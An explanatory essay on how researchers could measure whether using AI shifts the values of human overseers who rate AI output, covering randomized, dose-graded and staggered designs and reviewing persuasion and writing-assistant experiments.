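# Does AI Change Its Overseers' Values? Graded Exposure, Randomized Encouragement and Staggered Starts

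## What is being attributed to AI, and why is an exposed–unexposed split not enough?

Developers of artificial intelligence rely on people to judge their systems' output. A paid rater picks the better of two chatbot answers, a safety tester marks a reply as harmful or harmless, and an engineer approves or rejects a change that a coding agent proposes. All of them are overseers, people whose verdicts developers use to train, evaluate or approve AI systems. A verdict is an overseer's recorded judgment on one case.

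These verdicts are also used to train the AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, developers collect many verdicts and fit a separate model to predict them. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers earn high predicted scores. The chatbot therefore learns whatever standard the overseers applied. If that standard shifts, the next round of training aims at a new target, and nothing in the procedure detects the shift, because the procedure uses the verdicts themselves to define a good answer.

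Overseers also use AI, some of them all day. Their exposure, meaning how much or how intensely they interact with AI, might cause value drift, a lasting change in what they consider good or acceptable. Value drift does not include changes in what they know or how they use the rating scale. Verdicts also reflect background change, meaning change that politics, news, age or a new boss would have caused even without the overseer's own exposure to AI. A record of verdicts shows only the combined effect of all these changes.

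### Why even a helpful AI might change values

Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, set out the worry in two posts that Rohin Shah summarised in his Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field. Dai starts from the fact that machine learning systems often behave senselessly on inputs outside the range they learned from, and that an attacker can search for inputs that make them fail. Dai sees no reason to think human values are more robust. On this view, people judge sensibly within a limited range of situations and often judge badly outside it.

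An AI could move people out of that region while doing its best to serve them. It could give them power or novelty faster than their moral thinking can keep up, or games and social media more addictive than today's. If asked in good faith for moral advice, it could produce arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Dai adds a hostile version, in which people use their own AIs to manipulate other people's values. The attacker has the easier job because they can readily check whether the target has started to behave as they want, while the defender has to tell manipulation from useful information.

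A commenter on Dai's posts replied that the analogy is weaker than it looks. People have explicit reasoning as well as gut reactions, and should often be able to use it to notice when a situation is strange or an argument suspect. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved. Dai granted that reasoning might reach correct judgments given enough time and friendly company, but thought it could go badly wrong in the short or medium run. People can use intuition and reasoning to check each other, but both can err in the same direction.

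Neither side had measurements. The reply concedes that quick, intuitive value judgments would fail in unfamiliar settings. This is a problem for oversight, because an overseer with a long queue of cases has little time for anything but quick judgments. Shah agreed that the problems were real and hoped that training could rid overseers of them. We can't know whether such training works without measuring how much AI changes overseers.

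There is some evidence that talking to an AI can change people's moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral conversation. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating among the 47 people who completed the follow-up fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterward and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average among 26 people rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings for the control scenarios did not change significantly.

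The chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low. Extreme ratings tend to move back towards the middle when people are asked again, even without persuasion, and the control scenarios started near the middle on average, so this tendency could explain the difference between them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction of persuasion at random would have made those analyses largely unnecessary. The participants were also not overseers, and the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. The experiment makes AI-driven value drift plausible, but it doesn't show what happens to a rater who uses an ordinary assistant for a year.

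### How fast values move without AI

Society can also change within a year. American opinion on same-sex marriage, for example, is well measured, and most of the change came before chatbots. When Gallup first asked in 1996, 27% of US adults said that the law should recognise such marriages. Gallup (2021) reported 60% by the time of the Supreme Court's ruling in 2015 and 70% in May 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the General Social Survey, the share of adults who agreed that gay couples should have the right to marry rose from about one in ten in 1988 to 63% in the latest data, according to ABC News' *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed*.

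The yearly series fluctuates more than these milestones show. Gallup (2026) lists 44% in May 2010, 53% in May 2011 and 48% in December 2011. The 9-point rise is the largest between any two successive May polls in the series, but part of it is probably noise, since Gallup reports a sampling error of ±4 points for its 2026 poll. Some changes may not reflect values at all. Support rose from 33% in March 2004 to 42% that May, but in the May poll other questions about gay rights came first and the wording was slightly different.

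Background trends can also reverse. Support for same-sex marriage peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023 and had fallen to 65% by May 2026. Most of the fall came from Republicans, while Democrats and independents barely moved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026).

The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, so anyone who compared opinion before and after ChatGPT would find a 6-point drop and could attribute it to AI based only on timing. The party split suggests that background change may also differ between groups. Two groups of overseers with different politics could therefore drift apart over a few years even if nobody in either group used a chatbot.

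### What a 6-point gap means

In an invented example, a developer asks a panel of overseers to judge the same set of cases at the start and end of a year. They approve 40% of the cases at the start and 52% at the end. Half of the overseers use AI during the year. Approval rises by 15 percentage points among the users and 9 among the non-users, which averages to the panel's 12-point rise.

AI use cannot account for all 12 points of this invented rise, because the non-users changed too. Subtracting the non-users' 9 points from the users' 15 leaves 6, but whether AI caused that difference depends on how the users came to use it.

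Statisticians make the point precise with potential outcomes. Each overseer has two possible results for the year: Y(1), the change in approval if he or she uses AI, and Y(0), the change if he or she does not. The effect of AI use on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can ever observe both, since a person either used AI that year or did not. For a user, Y(0) is the missing figure, and it is exactly the background change defined above. Researchers therefore compare averages across groups, and the comparison has two parts:

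observed gap = average effect of AI on the users + selection gap

The selection gap is the average Y(0) of the users minus the average Y(0) of the non-users. It is how much more the users would have changed, on average, than the non-users if neither group had used AI.

Suppose first that the invented overseers chose for themselves. Those who took up AI may have been younger, fonder of novelty, or already growing more permissive. Their Y(0) is unknown, and the same invented rises of 15 and 9 points fit very different stories:

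| Rise the users would have shown without AI (invented) | Selection gap | Effect of AI on the users |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | −5 | +11 |
| 9 points | 0 | +6 |
| 15 points | +6 | 0 |
| 18 points | +9 | −3 |

In the last row, AI use held approval down, although users' approval rose more than anyone else's. An analyst can adjust for age, politics and any other recorded trait, but a taste for novelty probably isn't recorded.

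Suppose instead that the developer assigned AI use at random, by coin flip or software. Random assignment doesn't depend on age, politics or curiosity, so the two halves of the panel contain roughly the same mix of people, whose values would have changed in roughly the same ways without AI. The selection gap is then zero except for chance differences, which tend to shrink as the panel grows. The non-users' 9-point rise therefore estimates how much the users would have risen without AI. In this invented example, the users rose 15 points, of which 9 are background change and 6 come from AI. Since only half the panel used AI, it accounts for just 3 of the 12 points by which the panel's average rose.

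So a well-kept random split already removes background change common to both groups, and the analyst doesn't have to forecast public opinion or know what is driving it. A court ruling, an election or a new style guide from the employer affects both halves, so its effect drops out when the analyst subtracts one half's result from the other's. Changes that affect only some people, like the recent fall among Republicans, also drop out on average, because each half has its share of those people. If background change were the only problem, a random split would be enough.

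The 6 points in the invented panel are an intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference in outcome between the groups as randomly assigned, whatever their members did. An overseer who was assigned "no AI" and used it anyway still counts in the no-AI group, because moving such people to the other group would let personal choice back into the comparison, and the selection gap with it. If everyone follows their assignment, the intention-to-treat effect equals the average effect of AI use in the panel. If some people don't, it is still a fair comparison of the two instructions but no longer measures the effect of AI use.

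### Where a single split runs out

Some participants will probably ignore their assignment, and some people will probably refuse to take part at all. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of how AI tools affect software developers' productivity, and a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR concluded that this had probably made its estimate of the speed-up too low. It also suspected that a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour had affected who joined. Such refusals leave the comparison among participants valid but change which people it describes. In a trial of overseers, the people who refuse would tend to be those most attached to AI, who may well be the ones it has changed most.

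Overseers who join the trial and then break the no-AI rule cause a different problem. An overseer can avoid the chatbot at work but use it at home. The more of the no-AI half who do this, the more alike the two halves become, and the intention-to-treat effect shrinks towards zero even if AI use strongly influences values. A small gap between the halves could therefore mean that AI use has a weak effect or that many overseers broke the rule.

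Keeping the control group away from AI entirely would also cause problems. Dai had proposed that AI systems ultimately defer to idealised people living in a safe and familiar environment, rather than to real people whose values may have been corrupted. Shah objected in the Alignment Newsletter that in many circumstances he would trust real people with something at stake more than people reasoning about those circumstances from afar. The same objection applies to a control group kept away from AI. Overseers who have not used AI for a year may know less about the systems whose output they judge, so part of any gap between the groups could reflect differences in knowledge rather than values.

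The word "exposed" also covers very different kinds of AI use. One overseer might ask a chatbot to summarise a document once a week, while another argues through every case with it. METR found its own time measurements unreliable for developers who run several AI agents at once, which has little in common with asking an occasional question. An average effect hides these differences. The 6-point effect in the invented panel could be 6 points for every user, or 30 points for the fifth who use AI heavily and nothing for the rest, and a developer would want to respond quite differently to the two cases.

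A single comparison of users and non-users at the end of the year doesn't show how the effect varies with the amount of use or when it occurs. The invented 6 points might all have appeared in the first week, or the effect might still have been growing in December. A developer who wants to cap AI use at an hour a day needs to know whether one hour has much less effect than four, and one who wants to rotate overseers out before they drift needs to know how long drift takes. Teng and colleagues measured twice after the conversations, but could follow their participants for only about two weeks. AI may also affect non-users indirectly. If colleagues pass on attitudes they picked up from AI, some of the invented panel's 9 points are spillover from AI.

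Three designs keep random assignment but go beyond a single exposed–unexposed split. In a trial of graded exposure, researchers randomly assign overseers to different amounts of AI use, for example none, one hour a day or four hours a day, and examine how the change in verdicts varies with the amount. In randomized encouragement, everyone is free to choose, but researchers push a random subset of overseers towards or away from AI, such as with a free subscription or a bonus for abstaining. They then use the push to estimate the effect of AI use on the people whose use it changes. With staggered starts, every overseer eventually gets AI, but on a randomly assigned date, so researchers can compare those who have begun with those still waiting.

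## When does a changed verdict show a changed value?

Random assignment can show that AI use changed overseers' verdicts, but not that it changed their values, because verdicts also depend on what overseers know, how strict they are and what they are thinking about at the time.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to look over a business plan. The chatbot suggests several useful improvements and mentions only in its last line that the money will run out by spring. An overseer rejects this answer in January because it leaves the bad news until the end. In December she sees the same answer and approves it.

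She may now care less about candour and more about helpfulness, which is value drift if it lasts. Or she may have learned that users of this chatbot nearly always read to the last line, which changes her factual beliefs but not her values. She may have become more lenient, and now approve all sorts of answers that she would once have rejected. If she rates answers from 1 to 9, she may have got into the habit of giving a 7 where she used to give a 5, without thinking any better of the answer. She may have just spent ten minutes discussing start-ups with a chatbot, so that she is thinking about ambition rather than the user's savings, and would judge differently later that day. Or she may have deferred to an AI assistant that recommended approval.

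Leniency is the hardest of these to classify, because an overseer whose values have changed would give the same verdicts as one whose values haven't. An overseer who starts accepting mediocre answers because the queue is long hasn't changed her values, but one who sincerely comes to think they are acceptable has, since value drift includes changes in what an overseer considers acceptable. Leniency still differs from a change in weights, because it lets through more answers of every kind, while new weights favour some kinds over others. A chatbot trained on the December overseer's new weights could learn to bury bad news.

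### A model with two cases

A small model shows how to tell a change in weights from a change in leniency. All its numbers are invented. An overseer on the invented panel scores each answer for candour and helpfulness, and her chance of approving it depends on both:

log-odds of approval = candour weight × candour + helpfulness weight × helpfulness − threshold

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of approval divided by the chance of rejection. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of approval, 1 means 73% and 3 means 95%. The weights measure how much she cares about each quality, and the threshold is the weighted total of those qualities at which she is as likely to approve an answer as to reject it.

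She starts with weights of 2 on candour and 1 on helpfulness, and a threshold of 4. Case A, the answer about the business plan, scores 1 for candour and 3 for helpfulness. The log-odds that she approves it are 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 − 4 = 1, which is a probability of 73%.

If her weights change to 1 for candour and 1.5 for helpfulness, the log-odds for case A become 1 + 4.5 − 4 = 1.5. If her weights stay the same and only her threshold falls, from 4 to 3.5, the log-odds become 2 + 3 − 3.5 = 1.5. A researcher who looked only at case A would see the chance of approval rise from 73% to 82% either way.

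Case B is a blunt answer that contains little beyond a warning that the money will run out. It scores 3 for candour and 1 for helpfulness, and the overseer starts with a 95% chance of approving it. That chance falls to 62% after the change in weights but rises to 97% after the change in threshold. Lowering the threshold makes approval more likely for every answer, while shifting weight from candour to helpfulness makes it more likely for answers like A and less likely for answers like B.

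Two cases aren't always enough to tell higher weights from a lower threshold. Suppose both weights rise by 0.125, to 2.125 and 1.125, while the threshold stays at 4. The scores for candour and helpfulness add up to 4 in each case, so the log-odds of approval rise by 0.5 in both, and approval rises to 82% and 97%, the same as with the lower threshold. A third case, C, scores 1 on both qualities, and its chance of approval rises from 27% to 32% with the higher weights but to 38% with the lower threshold. The model has three unknowns, so a researcher needs at least three cases that don't all fall on a straight line when plotted by candour and helpfulness.

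The third case also helps with two other causes of a changed verdict:

| What changed (all figures invented) | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 73% | 95% | 27% |
| Weights move to 1 and 1.5 | 82% | 62% | 18% |
| Threshold falls to 3.5 | 82% | 97% | 38% |
| Answers become more extreme (all log-odds × 1.5) | 82% | 99% | 18% |
| She now thinks case A scores 3.5 for helpfulness | 82% | 95% | 27% |

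When answers become more extreme, she approves good answers and rejects poor ones more reliably, but she still gives candour twice the weight of helpfulness. With the new weights, candour counts for two-thirds as much as helpfulness. The ratio between the weights is therefore a better sign of changed values than the approval rate for any single case.

A change in factual beliefs can be much harder to detect than the last row suggests. Suppose she comes to believe that every warning does half as much good as she had thought, and every useful suggestion one and a half times as much. This halves all the candour scores and multiplies all the helpfulness scores by 1.5, which gives exactly the same verdicts as changing the weights to 1 and 1.5. Testing more cases would not show whether her beliefs or her weights had changed. The researcher would have to ask her about the facts, such as how many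 users she thinks will notice the warning, or specify them in the case description.

When overseers choose the better of two answers, as paid raters often do, leniency doesn't affect the choice because the same threshold applies to both answers. Suppose the log-odds of choosing B over A equal the log-odds of approving B minus the log-odds of approving A. The invented overseer then chooses B 88% of the time both at the start and after her threshold falls, but 27% of the time after her weights change. Such choices are therefore a good way to look for changed weights, though they can't show whether she has become more lenient.

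These percentages are probabilities, but an overseer gives only one verdict on a case at a time, so researchers have to average over many people or many similar cases. If 100 overseers judged case B, a fall from 95% to 62% would be easy to detect, but a rise from 95% to 97% would be hard to distinguish from sampling error of about 2 points. The average can also hide differences between overseers. If half of them changed their weights and the other half their thresholds, approval of case B would be about 80%, which matches neither explanation.

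### Judging the same cases again

Comparing January with December requires anchor cases, which researchers keep unchanged and ask overseers to judge at several dates. Without them, approval might rise only because the chatbots' answers had improved. The invented panel judged the same cases at the start and end of the year, so better answers can't explain why its approval rose from 40% to 52%.

A case can change even if its text stays the same. An answer about tax rules can be right in January and wrong in December. An answer that looked impressive in January may look ordinary to someone who has since seen hundreds of better ones. Researchers can avoid the first problem by choosing cases whose facts won't go out of date. The second is harder to avoid, because seeing better answers may be part of how AI exposure affects an overseer.

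Judging a case also affects how people judge it next time. They may remember their earlier answer and repeat it, notice something they had missed, or guess what the researchers are looking for. Even practice at a simple task can change people's judgments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. Before they had seen any answers from an AI, a small bias in their judgments shrank from 52.2% in the first block of trials to 49.2% over the next four.

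Random assignment removes much of this problem, because both groups take the same tests. In the invented panel, non-users rose 9 points. Suppose 3 of those points came from judging the cases a second time. The users' 15-point rise would include the same 3, so the difference between the groups would still be 6. This works only if the first test doesn't change how AI affects people. An overseer who remembers rejecting case A in January may feel bound to reject it again, and then the study will understate AI's influence on overseers who never gave a first verdict.

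In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied whether a biased writing assistant changes people's opinions about social media. They left out the first test because they worried that anyone who stated an opinion beforehand would stick to it. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had believed before the experiment. But the assistant had affected these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. So a researcher can't safely replace a missing January verdict by asking the overseer in December what they would have said.

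A developer could instead give the anchor cases in January to a random half of the panel. If the December gap between AI users and non-users is about the same in both halves, the January test probably made little difference to the effect of AI. Alternatively, the developer could use different but equivalent cases at each date, though it is hard to make them equivalent.

A different precaution, removing the AI before the test, is needed to guard against deference. When the participants judging faces could see an AI's answer and revise their own, they changed their answer on about 33% of trials if the AI disagreed and on 0.3% if it agreed. People who defer that often while the AI is present may still hold their original view.

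Some of what people learn from an AI can persist after they stop using it without being a value. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified cases with help from an AI that made a systematic error, and those who weren't warned tended to learn the error and repeat it. In one of the three experiments, a general warning made people less likely to copy the error when they decided alone, but didn't stop them from following the AI's wrong suggestions while it was helping them. An overseer could likewise learn a mistaken rule for spotting harmful answers and apply it long after she stopped using the assistant. Her verdicts would then have changed only because she was wrong about the facts.

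### A shift that faded within minutes

The thoughts that a conversation with an AI brings to mind don't disappear as soon as the AI is removed. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested how long such an effect lasts. They gave 200 US adults three tasks in a single session, typically lasting about half an hour. In each task, participants read a dilemma posted online, wrote advice for the poster, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In one dilemma, taking a better-paid job would mean leaving a city that the poster's partner liked.

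In the middle task, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything, and named no values in the instructions. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used AI in the first or last task.

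In the questionnaire, participants read short portraits of people and rated from 1 to 6 how much each person was like them. The researchers compared ratings for personal values, such as achievement and independence, with ratings for social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Immediately after the conversations, each chatbot group had moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal values than the group that read the fixed text, a moderate effect of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. After the next task the differences were between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant.

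A lasting change in values doesn't fit this pattern. Deference doesn't fit either, because the chatbots made no recommendation that participants could follow. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the conversations briefly made some values more prominent in people's minds. The last task took only about six minutes, so researchers who test people straight after a conversation could easily mistake a passing influence for value drift.

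The researchers also corrected for differences in how people use the rating scale. Someone who gives every portrait a 5 has the same priorities as someone who gives every portrait a 3, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from his or her scores. After the conversations, concern for others appeared to fall on the corrected scores, but the uncorrected ratings for it had barely changed. Most of the apparent fall came from participants rating achievement and similar values higher, which raised the average that was subtracted.

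To avoid repeating questions, Rahman and colleagues divided the 57 portraits into three sets of 19 and used a different set after each task. In a preliminary study with 100 other people, scores from each set correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with scores from the full questionnaire. But average scores on some values differed between sets by up to 0.37 points, nearly as much as the effect of the conversations. They therefore varied the order of the sets and adjusted for the differences. A developer who used one set of anchor cases in January and another in December would need to do the same, or a difference between the sets could be mistaken for a change in the overseers.

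The return to normal was also less complete than the averages suggest. Between the second and third questionnaires, the chatbot groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the comparison group, which had read the fixed text, rose by 0.11, accounting for about a third of the narrowing. By the last task, people in the chatbot groups also differed less from one another in how strongly they favoured some values over others, while differences within the comparison group had grown. It isn't clear why this happened or how long it lasted.

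The chatbot groups typically spent almost four minutes longer on the middle task, so extra time to think may explain some of the shift. Rahman and colleagues didn't score which course of action the advice favoured, so the experiment shows a change in stated values but doesn't show that anyone changed their verdict on what the person with the dilemma should do.

A temporary effect could still matter for training. If overseers discuss every case with a chatbot before they decide, it could affect every verdict the developer collects. The trained model would then learn a standard that the overseers don't hold when they haven't recently used the chatbot.

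### Moral ratings two weeks later

The ratings in the Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues were still different two weeks after a five-minute conversation. A difference after that long cannot easily be explained by deference to a chatbot that was present or by thoughts briefly brought to mind. A general change in leniency cannot easily explain it either, because ratings rose for some acts and fell for others. But regression to the mean could explain both the lasting difference and the opposite movements, because extreme ratings tend to move back towards the middle, which is where the chatbot was pushing them.

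Someone who would usually rate an act 6 might rate it 8 on a harsh day, and the chatbot would then argue for leniency. The next rating would probably be lower whatever the chatbot wrote. Likewise, an unusually low rating would tend to rise. The eight scenarios had average ratings of 4.6 to 4.9 in a pilot study, so the chatbot was pushing people in roughly the direction their ratings would have drifted anyway.

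The main comparison with the control scenarios doesn't remove this drift. Teng and colleagues counted a change in a scenario discussed with the persuasive chatbot as positive if it went in the chatbot's direction, which was nearly always towards the middle. For control scenarios, they counted every rise as positive and every fall as negative. Regression to the mean would therefore add up in the persuasion scores and largely cancel out in the control scores. After two weeks, the scores were 0.158 for persuasion and 0.030 for control, but regression could explain some or all of that gap.

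Teng and colleagues recognised the problem and split the control scenarios by whether participants had first rated them above or below 5. They compared each group with the scenarios the chatbot had tried to change that started on the same side of 5. Over the few minutes of the conversation, ratings of the targeted scenarios moved in the chatbot's direction, while ratings of the matched controls stayed about the same. The difference was statistically significant for both leniency (p = 0.045) and strictness (p = 0.008).

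This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of an immediate effect. Participants had given the first rating only minutes earlier and may have remembered it, which would hide regression in the control ratings. The control conversations were about unrelated topics, such as whether people preferred cats or dogs, so some of the change could have come from spending five minutes thinking about the act, whichever way the chatbot argued.

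To measure change over the following two weeks, the researchers compared the second and third ratings. Control ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly, as regression to the mean would predict, while ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this difference, which was also significant (p = 0.033), as evidence that persuasion lasted. But the fall in control ratings narrowed the gap between the groups, so the result is consistent with either a lasting effect or one that mostly brought forward a fall that would have happened anyway. For ratings that started below 5, the corresponding difference wasn't significant (p = 0.120).

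It would be more useful to compare the change from the first rating to the last, but the researchers did not report this comparison against matched controls. They could make it with the data they already have by counting a change in a control scenario as positive if it went in the direction the chatbot would have argued, and then comparing the totals after two weeks. Until someone does this, the experiment is much better evidence for an immediate effect of persuasion than for a lasting one.

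Participants also rated how severely the person in each scenario should be punished, and those results were inconsistent. Immediately after the conversations, punishment ratings had shifted somewhat in the chatbot's direction compared with the controls, but this difference was gone two weeks later. When the researchers analyzed each direction separately, the chatbot's arguments for strictness raised punishment ratings significantly only at the follow-up, from 3.2 to 4.3. Its arguments for leniency had no significant effect at any point.

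Teng and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's instructions concerned immorality, not punishment, and that punishment is a separate judgment built on earlier ones. That is plausible, but it limits what the experiment can show about values. A person who has come to care less about favouritism should usually want milder punishment for it and judge new cases of it more leniently. Participants rated only the same eight scenarios, so they might have changed their minds about one manager and one relative without changing any general standard. In the invented model's terms, the experiment retested case A and had no case B.

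### Writing with a biased assistant

Experiments on writing assistants avoid the problem with regression because the researchers chose the direction of influence at random or fixed it in advance. Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which the researchers set up to argue that social media is good or that it is bad. They could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or ignore it.

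People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that it is good, and the critical assistant had about as large an effect in the other direction. Their opinions also changed, though less. In a later survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinion the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19).

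Laziness doesn't explain the whole effect on the posts. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Those who wrote quickly shifted more, but people who spent four to six minutes on their posts still shifted. Few participants suspected that the study was about the assistant's effect on opinions (about 14% mentioned the possibility), and most considered its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

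But a changed answer about social media may not reflect a changed value. Two people who care equally about teenagers' happiness can disagree about social media because they have different beliefs about what it does to teenagers. The assistant may have mentioned benefits or harms participants hadn't considered. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information is the whole explanation, partly because the effect appeared from the first sentence and didn't grow as the assistant offered more arguments. People may also have inferred their opinion from what they had just written.

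*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later study by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others that tested the role of information more directly. In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an assistant that favoured it, while others read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing alone. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with people who had no help, and it had more effect than the list. If the arguments alone were responsible, the list should have worked about as well, unless people paid it less attention.

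Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the assistant's words. This suggests that seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift them, but the evidence is weaker than the main comparison because these participants chose to reject every suggestion and may have held different opinions from the start.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before the writing task, so they had time to forget their exact answers. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, but not in the control group. Dolan reports that telling people the assistant was biased, either before or after the task, made no difference.

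Warnings had worked better in the experiments on AI errors, where people classified cases that had right and wrong answers. It may be easier to resist a mistake than an opinion, or the warnings may have differed in other ways. Either way, a developer shouldn't assume that telling overseers about an assistant's bias will protect their verdicts, or that overseers will notice if it doesn't. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people's ratings of a chatbot didn't predict how far their stated values moved.

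### Overseers who use AI all day

The participants in these experiments were volunteers, mostly recruited online, not working overseers. They gave opinions about everyday dilemmas, social media or public policy. An overseer has written guidelines, sees hundreds of similar cases and may have to justify a verdict to a manager. Guidelines could make verdicts more stable by leaving less room for personal values, but judging so many cases could make overseers quicker to accept an assistant's recommendation. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

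In the experiments on values and opinions, people also spent only minutes with the AI, and only Teng and colleagues asked for new ratings weeks later. If a shift that fades within minutes happens every day, it might never add up to a lasting change, it might become a habit, or overseers might get used to the assistant and stop responding to it. Month-long trials come closer to working life but cover only a fraction of the year that the invented panel spends with AI.

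Long exposure also makes delayed testing harder. If an overseer uses AI all day, at work and at home, its short-term influence never wears off. The developer can ask her to stop for two weeks, but after a year of use she may have lost some of her ability to find errors without help. She might then approve a bad answer because she missed the problem, even though her values hadn't changed. Factual questions about each anchor case would help here too, because they would show whether she had noticed the problem.

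At the end of the year, the developer of the invented panel could randomly divide the AI users into three groups. One would judge the anchor cases with the assistant open, one without it but straight after a working session, and one after two weeks without AI. If approval of case A were much higher with the assistant open than straight after a session, deference would be the likely reason. A further drop after two weeks would suggest that recent conversations had been affecting the verdicts. If users still approved of case A more and case B less than non-users did after those two weeks, but gave the same answers to the factual questions, a change in values would be the best explanation. The developer would still have to decide whether the overseers had learned something or been misled.

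## What do several randomized doses of exposure show?

A developer who wants to know how much AI use is too much can randomly assign overseers to several doses (different amounts or intensities of exposure).

Researchers can measure dose in several ways. Hours of use are easy to log, but an hour spent fixing commas counts the same as an hour spent debating whether a blunt answer is unkind. The number of assisted cases is a closer measure of how much judging was done with AI, though fast workers will get larger doses than slow ones unless researchers fix the number. The share of cases with AI advice is easy to control, because software can show the assistant's recommendation on a random fifth or half of an overseer's queue. But someone who judges 300 cases a week with advice on a fifth of them sees 60 recommendations, the same number as someone who judges 60 cases with advice on all of them,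 though only the first still practices judging alone.

Researchers can also vary how strongly an assistant is slanted, such as how strongly it favours helpfulness over candour. A strength of zero means an assistant with no added slant, rather than no assistant. The strength can also be negative, meaning that the assistant is slanted towards candour instead.

Measuring exposure in the wrong unit can hide an effect. If drift depends on how many recommendations overseers have seen, groups that differ in hours may hardly differ in that number. Two hours a week for 25 weeks may also have a different effect from ten hours a week for five weeks, though both total 50 hours. The FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), a US guideline for drug manufacturers, similarly notes that the response to a medicine may depend on the total taken so far, or on how long the patient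 has been taking it, rather than on the daily amount.

### Four groups instead of two

With several doses, each overseer has one possible result for every dose instead of just two. Y(d) is the change in an overseer's approval rate if he or she gets dose d. The average over the panel is the dose-response function:

m(d) = average of Y(d) over all overseers in the panel

The value at zero dose, m(0), is the background change, and m(d) − m(0) is the average effect of dose d compared with no AI. Each randomly assigned group, or arm, of the trial provides an estimate of m(d) at one dose.

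Suppose the developer of the invented panel randomly divides it into arms that use AI for 0, 2, 5 and 10 hours a week. After a year, approval has risen by 9, 10.2, 12 and 15 percentage points. These invented figures lie on a straight line:

rise in approval = 9 + 0.6 × hours per week

The intercept of 9 is background change, and the slope of 0.6 means each weekly hour of AI adds 0.6 points over the year. Another 5 points of background change in every arm would raise the intercept to 14 but leave the slope at 0.6.

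A trend test uses all the arms together to check whether the slope differs from zero by more than chance would explain. If each arm's average has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 1.5 points, also an invented figure, then the 1.2-point gap between the 0-hour and 2-hour arms has a standard error of 2.1 points. That gap by itself is almost no evidence of an effect. But the slope has a standard error of only 0.2, so it is three standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of an effect.

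The FDA accepts a significant trend across doses as evidence, even if not every pair of doses differs significantly, but a manufacturer that wants to recommend the lowest dose must show that this dose works. A developer that wants to declare 2 hours a week harmless should likewise look at the 2-hour arm separately. In the invented trial, the estimate for that arm is too imprecise to rule out a rise of several points, unless the developer assumes that the relationship between dose and effect is a straight line.

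The middle arms make it harder to detect whether AI has any effect. If the developer had split the same number of overseers between just two arms, with 0 and 10 hours, the 6-point gap would have been four standard errors from zero instead of three. The extra arms are worth having only if the developer needs to know the effects of doses between 0 and 10 hours.

Even a straight line describes the panel's average and may not describe any individual. For example, each overseer might be unaffected up to some personal limit, after which his or her approval rate jumps by 6 points. If the limits are spread evenly between 0 and 10 hours, a fifth of the panel will have jumped at 2 hours, half at 5 and everyone at 10. The average approval rate would then be 1.2, 3 and 6 points above background, exactly as on the straight line. A cap of 2 hours would fully protect the four-fifths of overseers whose limits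 are higher and do nothing for the rest.

### When 2 hours is already enough

The effect of AI may not keep growing with use. In the next table, the first column of results repeats the straight-line case. In the second, the effect reaches its full size by 2 hours. In the third, it peaks at 5 hours and is gone at 10, perhaps because heavy users tire of the assistant and stop listening to it.

| Hours of AI a week (all figures invented) | Steady effect | Complete by 2 hours | Peaks at 5 hours |
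|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 15 | 13 |
| 5 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Slope of the best straight line | 0.6 | 0.45 | −0.08 |
| Intercept of that line | 9 | 11.6 | 11.8 |

In the last column, AI adds 6 points at 5 hours, but a developer who looked only at the slope would conclude that it does nothing. In the middle column, fitting a straight line gives an intercept of 11.6 points, but the overseers without AI rose by only 9. The average of the arm without AI is therefore a safer estimate of background change than the intercept.

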